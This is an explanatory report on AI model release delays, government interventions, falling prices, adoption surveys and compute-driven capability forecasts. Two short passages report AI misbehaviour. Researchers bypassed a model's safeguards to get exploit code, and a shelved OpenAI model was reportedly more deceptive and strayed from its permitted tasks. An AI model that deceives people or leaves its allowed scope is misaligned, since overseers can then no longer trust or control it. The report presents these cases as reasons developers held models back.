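Start-ups and smaller AI developers waited longest. They couldn't match the five-year contracts that larger companies signed, and by March they could hardly find H100s, H200s or B200s to rent for any length of time. In early December a buyer could at last reserve up to 20,000 GB300 chips on a shorter contract, but the rental would not begin until February 2027.

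## How long do users wait for the strongest models?

A lack of chips is only one reason people can't use an existing model. Companies also hold models back because they fear misuse or because safety tests went poorly, and in June 2026 the US government began to intervene in releases. As a result, companies often use a staged release, giving a model to selected users first and to everyone else later, if at all.

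Companies announce when a model goes on sale, but they rarely say when their own staff started using it. The last column of this table shows when a cheaper model, or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), could do about as well.

| Model | First use by staff | Restricted release | General release | Cheaper or open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Early version by November 2023 | None announced | September 2024 | January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) |
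| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (as Fable 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5, 60% cheaper) |
| GPT-5.6 | Date unknown | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Not established |

OpenAI took about ten months to turn its early reasoning system into a product, o1. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The public waited 15 weeks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For the first six weeks, that level of ability was largely confined to Anthropic, and for the next nine it was shared only with selected partners. These figures somewhat overstate the delay, because staff first used early versions that the developers were still improving.

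A wait of 15 weeks is slightly longer than the time between some new versions. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that pace, the public would usually be about one version behind the company's staff.

### Who had Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking that Mythos Preview was unlikely to damage its systems before giving staff wide access. This was the first time it had done so with a model.

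About 50 outside organisations had access to the model in April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the access programme, lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. The figure of about 40 in news reports from April excludes the launch partners (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

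Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, though Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free credits.

### Security or capacity?

Anthropic's stated reason for the limit was security. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic chose to withhold the model even though its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require it to.

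There are also reasons to suspect a shortage of chips. Anthropic was already limiting customers' use of its existing models that spring. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as the company's Opus models, which suggests it was expensive to run. The general release came about a month after Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre. The $100 million in free credits doesn't show that the company had spare chips, since it was little more than one day's revenue at April's rate.

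The June releases are better evidence for the security explanation. Anthropic released two versions of one model at the same price. It sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, but offered Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, only to existing partners. Both versions need about the same computing power, so a chip shortage can't explain why one stayed restricted. A shortage also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic wouldn't sell Mythos Preview in April to businesses that pay by the token, since a high enough price would have limited their demand.

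Capacity would still have limited access if the safeguards had been ready sooner. Even in June, Anthropic had too few chips to keep Fable 5 in its flat-rate plans for long. Security therefore explains most of the nine-week wait for customers who pay by the token. Either security or capacity alone would probably have kept subscribers waiting.

The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This part of the delay seems to have depended more on engineers' time than on chips.

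### What the public still can't use

Anthropic said that in more than 95% of sessions, Fable 5 never switched to the weaker model and performed about as well as Mythos 5. It also said Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So for ordinary work, users' wait for a model about as strong as Mythos Preview ended on 9 June.

The wait hasn't ended for people who want the restricted skills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the latest version, security teams and life scientists have to apply for access through verification programmes. These checks also cover advanced hacking skills in the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Someone who can't pass them may never get access, however many chips Anthropic has.

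The safeguards reduce performance very little for most other users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

One company's caution also has limited effect if a competitor sells something similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made exceptionally large gains in hacking ability in April 2026, though they weren't necessarily equally good. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June, so some of the ability that worried Anthropic had reached the public without Anthropic releasing it.

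### When governments step in

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, it later explained, it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality.

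The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

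According to Anthropic, most customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a skill that older models also had. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the episode still shows how quickly a government can take a model away from people who already depend on it.

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 initially only to government-approved partners, its first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 partners got the model on 26 June. The Commerce Department then approved a wider release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

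OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making it routine. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order signed that month directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access.

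A routine 30-day wait would have a small effect at today's pace of progress. If some measure of capability grows fourfold a year, a public model released 30 days late is behind by a factor of only 1.12. The wait would become much longer if officials needed more time to test more capable models.

The European Union can also keep models off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A model banned in the EU could still be on sale elsewhere, so how long customers wait may come to depend on where they live.

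### Models that fail their tests

OpenAI planned to release its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

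OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got a successor to the shelved model within two months of the original release window. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but one shelved model is too little evidence to estimate by how much. Unlike the delay from a fixed testing period, the delay from these requirements could grow if more capable models are harder to make safe.

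So far, these delays have mainly affected when customers get a model. A proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, could also delay when a model is built. On 30 November, they suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

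Companies would need a shared way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay within the limit while its models kept getting better at practical work.

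### How quickly prices fall

A generally available model can still cost too much for most people. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), although Anthropic argued that customers would pay less per completed task.

High prices tend not to last. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 47% every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That is faster than the price of electricity, computing power, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

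In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at about 725-fold. This is much faster than is typical. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 40-fold in that time.

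*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, with the price of a given level of performance falling five- to tenfold a year. It cites earlier studies whose estimates range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

In a more recent comparison across a broader set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). At Roodman's average rate, that almost sevenfold fall would take about nine months. It actually took less than five, because Astra was not yet public in early July, when GPT-5.6 was still OpenAI's most advanced public model.

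### From $55 to $1

A long coding session with Mythos Preview might use 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. At April 2026 prices, that session would cost $55, with $50 for input and $5 for output. A large company might readily pay that. If a session cost $1 instead, someone could run one every working day for about $20 a month, the price of an ordinary AI subscription.

The time this takes depends on how quickly the cost falls:

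years = ln(starting cost / target cost) / ln(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Time to reach $1 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $11.00 | 2.5 years | October 2028 |
| 10-fold | $5.50 | 1.7 years | January 2028 |
| 13-fold | $4.20 | 1.6 years | November 2027 |

The cost of this session at first fell faster than any of these rates. In June, Fable 5 cut it to $22, a drop of 60% in nine weeks. With Mythos 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the session costs $17.60. If the cost had fallen 13-fold a year, the session would have cost about $10 by early December on a model only as good as Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5.2 is stronger, and a smaller model may already do the same work for less.

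Real sessions would cost less than this from the start, because providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which can be about 95% of the input in a long session. Anthropic cut its price for already-processed text by 75% with Fable 5.1.

The forecast's main weakness is that it applies a trend in benchmark scores to long practical tasks. A small, cheap model may match an older, larger one on exam questions but make more mistakes over hundreds of steps. If so, the programmer would have to wait longer than the table indicates, or pay for failed attempts.

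### Waiting for a model to download

Open-weight models also limit how long users wait, because developers can't cap the use of these models or withdraw them. Tests give different estimates of how far they trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
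| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How far behind are open models?* reports longer lags, which may be the better guide to practical use because its private benchmarks use unpublished questions that developers can't train on, even by accident. Training on public benchmark questions could also make cheap closed models look better than they are, which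 is another reason to treat the 13-fold fall in cost with caution.

AISI's figure is shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack and that users can easily bypass the safeguards on models they download.

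If the lag is six to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Nobody seems to have shown such a match directly, but Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering unknown flaws, which Mythos Preview could do. Even so, restricting Mythos Preview probably gave defenders a head start of months rather than years.

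An open-weight model may not be the cheapest way for most users to get an older capability. The largest ones need expensive servers, and Tabarrok points out that closed models of a given ability are also rapidly becoming cheaper to run. Smaller open-weight models eventually reach the same capability without needing a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a model running on a home computer will be able to match Mythos Preview's benchmark scores by about April 2027.

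## How fast do people and firms use what is available?

Many people and firms don't use AI that is already cheap and widely available, so weak demand could slow its spread more than a shortage of chips does. Measured demand depends heavily on whether one counts people who have tried a chatbot, people who use one regularly, or the much smaller group who run agents all day.

### From trying AI to relying on it

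Two thirds of Americans had tried AI by early 2026, according to SurveyMonkey's *AI Sentiment study*. In a March poll by Ipsos and Epoch AI, half of US adults said they had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). But in a February Pew Research Center survey, only 24% said they used chatbots every day, and 4% almost constantly.

Polls from the same months can disagree. In the same quarter, SurveyMonkey found that 33% of Americans used AI daily or weekly, while Ipsos found 50%. Comparing one pollster's results over time is safer. SurveyMonkey's figure had risen from 26% a year earlier. SSRS (2026) found a much faster rise in weekly use, from 52% in February to 65% in May.

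Many people also use AI at work, but often only occasionally. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February and found that half used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily.

People usually still do most of the work themselves. Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks in July for Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). AI did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of those who designed software, and for fewer than 7% in every other task. But a fifth of workers said AI now handled something they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

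Good counts of people who run agents are hard to find, but the consulting firm McKinsey surveys companies about their use of them. Its latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

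### Why business surveys range from 25% to 90%

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% said yes in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Other sources give much higher figures.

| What counts as use | Share | Period |
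|---|---|---|
| US business used AI in the last two weeks | 24.6% | September to October 2026 |
| US business in Ramp's sample paid for AI that month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Executive says the firm uses AI (four countries) | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Respondent says the organisation regularly uses AI (97 countries) | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 |

The second and fourth figures appear in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp, a business payments company, counts a firm as soon as it pays for any AI product, and its customers may not be typical. The fourth figure comes from a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

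The Census figure is low partly because it gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI last winter. Staff may also use AI without their employer counting it. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

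Survey wording also affects measured AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from about 10% to 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Later results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

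If the Census figure keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, half of American businesses will use AI in late 2029. The number of businesses using it grew only about 1.4-fold in the past year, while Epoch AI estimates that total token use had been growing about tenfold a year. Most of the growth in tokens must therefore come from people who use AI much more than before.

### Which jobs, firms and countries

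Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison's chart of the Census data puts use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21% to 24% among those with fewer than 50. The information and finance sectors also use AI more than most, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Health care's rate, 27.6%, was slightly above the national average, but the survey doesn't distinguish between clinics that use AI to write letters and those that use it to diagnose patients.

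Differences in AI use between tasks are larger. In Epoch AI's July survey, 57% of workers who designed software used AI for it, compared with 46% of those who analysed data and 25% of those who maintained records. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. The study also found that by the end of 2024, AI had helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States.

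Some of the variation depends on employers. Ipsos reports that in a poll commissioned by Google, workers whose employers gave them both AI tools and guidance were 2.5 times as likely to use AI. Google sells such tools, and firms whose staff are keen to use AI may be more likely to offer them, so the guidance probably explains only part of the difference.

Comparisons between countries are weaker. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, an average of fewer than 18 per country. Yotzov and colleagues asked the same questions in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over the next three years, compared with an average of 1.4% across the four countries. Both figures are expectations, and all four countries are rich.

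### Why diffusion might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that slow adoption is normal even for very important technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of new methods, the development of products that apply them, and the diffusion of those products through the economy. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but they expect diffusion to take decades because it depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change.

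They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, once owners had redesigned buildings and production lines and retrained their workers. Similarly, a law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same procedures may save some time but not handle many more cases.

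Safety-critical work changes even more slowly. A hospital or airline that lets AI act alone is still liable for its mistakes, so it has good reason to test the system at length and keep people checking the results. One of the essay's examples is a tool that the health records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. People would still need to check a more capable model for this kind of error.

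Firms have recently forecast their use of AI accurately. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. An earlier forecast was too high, which supported the idea that adoption meets unexpected obstacles. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

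### Is AI different from electricity?

One reply is that earlier technologies required new equipment in every home or factory, whereas people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. Verasight found that AI had spread among American adults about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that the typical firm had invested little in new capital, unlike in earlier waves of technology.

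Revenue has also grown unusually fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, which would be hard to explain if customers were only experimenting. And AI may speed up its own spread by doing some of the work of adoption, such as connecting old software to new. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with AI coding tools.

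These replies address the need to buy equipment better than the need to reorganise work. Verasight's comparison counts anyone who used AI even once in the past month, which costs nothing, whereas a television was expensive in the 1950s. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" and focused mostly on subscriptions. A firm can buy a subscription in minutes, but doing so doesn't change its procedures. The growth in revenue is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss, because it shows that some uses, particularly in programming, can spread very quickly even if most of the economy changes slowly.

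### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good test of whether heavy use leads to better results, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, using their public activity and Microsoft's internal data on who used which tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

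The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Together they greatly increased the amount of code, but the increase was smaller at each step towards a finished product. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a version for people to use.

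| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose that code and human review matter equally in producing software, and set both to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

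output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code without adding review raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add hardly anything more. Doubling both code and review doubles output. Better AI would therefore help much more if it could also do the reviewing.

The study isn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt an agent just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. They had little direct evidence on software quality, and their data leave out most programs that companies write for their own use. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, so results vary widely with the tools and the people.

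Releasing more apps doesn't guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose by varying amounts on the three stores and changed little on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

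### Why executives see little effect

AI's reported effects across whole companies are smaller still. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. 89% reported that AI had no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment over the same period. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

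The Census Bureau's results on jobs are similar. In its survey last winter, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. But only 18% of these businesses used AI. If they account for all the changes, about a quarter of them reported an effect on employment, split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

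Executives may also miss gains that are real but small. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of workers who had used AI in the last week said it had saved them one to two hours. If 40% of all workers saved two hours in a 40-hour week, they would save 2% of total working time. Few executives could distinguish a 2% change from ordinary changes in sales, and the time saved increases sales only if workers use it to produce something that customers buy. And in Epoch AI's survey, about one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before.

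The executives' survey is also dated, because much of its three-year period came before capable agents were widely available. It is better evidence about early chatbots than about the tools of late 2026. More recent results still show a gap between individuals and companies. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity, but most enterprises had yet to see earnings grow as a result, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026).

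### How a few users can fill the chips

Low adoption and a shortage of chips can coexist because some people use far more AI than others. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 500 don't use AI, 495 each send ten chat requests a day, and five each run 20 agent sessions a day. At 6,800 tokens per request and 1.9 million per session, the five heavy users consume about 190 million tokens a day, or 85% of the total, while everyone else consumes about 34 million.

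That overstates their share of the computing, because most of the text in an agent session is repeated and takes less work to process. If repeated text takes a tenth as much work as new text, the five still account for about 45% of the computing load. If all 500 non-users started chatting, the load would rise by just over half. If 50 of the 495 light users began running agents as heavily as the first five, it would rise more than fivefold.

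Business spending on AI is similarly uneven. In July 2026, the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times as much as the typical business, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The typical business therefore spent about $12 per employee, less than the price of one ordinary subscription. The top 10% spent roughly $650.

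Anthropic's chip shortage in spring 2026 fits this pattern. In three polls that March and April, only 3.0% to 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic still had too few chips to serve its customers at busy times, partly because programmers were running agents for hours.

Slow adoption has therefore kept the shortage smaller than it could have been. It does little to slow AI research directly, because AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models. It would affect research mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips.

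### Telling the two limits apart

If chip supply is the limit, use should jump soon after a company raises its usage caps, and customers should be willing to pay more for immediate access. If demand is the limit, cheaper or more generous plans should increase use only slightly, and chips should stand idle even at busy hours. Companies could settle much of this question by publishing how fully they use their chips and how use changes when they raise a cap.

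The evidence suggests that different limits affect different people. Anthropic's outages and its willingness to pay extra for short-term compute show that a shortage of chips limited heavy users in 2026. A business that spends $12 per employee has probably not run into that limit. Most of ChatGPT's free users had not run into it in 2025 either, since more of them used reasoning models as soon as OpenAI's software began choosing the model for them.

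If the limits were organisational instead, firms would have plenty of access to AI and use it heavily, but finished work would increase much less than output on the tasks that AI speeds up. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in software. A stronger test would compare firms that changed how they review and approve work with similar firms that had the same tools but kept their old procedures. If output rose much more at the firms that changed, their old procedures had been holding them back.

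## Would slower growth in compute slow capability?

If growth in computing power slows towards the end of the decade, better algorithms might keep AI improving at the same pace, or progress might slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it would slow. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

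METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in 2025. It times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours.

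From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) found the same long-run rate after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones.

### Why capability might grow in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore has the same effect as doubling the compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need experimental compute, E:

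dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, within months by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. From then on:

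growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

"Growth" here means the exponential growth rate, so twofold growth a year is half as fast as fourfold growth. The growth of the time horizon is then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. If companies keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total:

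growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have stayed roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Better algorithms can't make up for slower growth in compute, because researchers also have less compute to find them.

An agent that can complete eight-hour tasks needs a 21-fold increase in task length, or 4.4 doublings, to reach 167-hour tasks, which are about a month of work. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 31 months. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, each doubling takes 14 months and the whole increase takes about 61 months.

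### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models that each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

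A single line fitted the 30 data points well, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with less text per parameter. The team used the Chinchilla formula to work out the least compute that could have produced an equally good model in each case. With these figures, the R-squared rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would nearly triple the time horizon.

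Two families are a small sample, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. If the flattening is real, each further increase in compute adds less capability than the one before, and a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays. The test also covers only half of the argument, because it shows how capability changes with training compute but not whether better algorithms depend mainly on experiments or on researchers.

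### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030.

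Agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implied. The delay would be seven years for month-long tasks at 80% reliability, but only about two years for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone that was four years away will take five, since the last year of progress will take two. One that was eight years away will take 13.

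### The forecast and the results of 2026

Progress in 2026 was much faster than Whitfill and colleagues had forecast. Their forecast implied that AI would complete week-long tasks in around 2028 on the past trend, or around 2030 in their slowdown scenario. In November 2026, METR updated its trend with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

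The acceleration began before 2026. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Even so, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January 2026 forecast was too low. She had expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, while a seven-month doubling time implied slightly less than 20.

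Compute hasn't grown fast enough to explain a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so on Whitfill and colleagues' theory, compute should also have grown about tenfold a year. But Epoch AI's spending figures imply that it grew at most about fourfold at OpenAI and fivefold at Anthropic.

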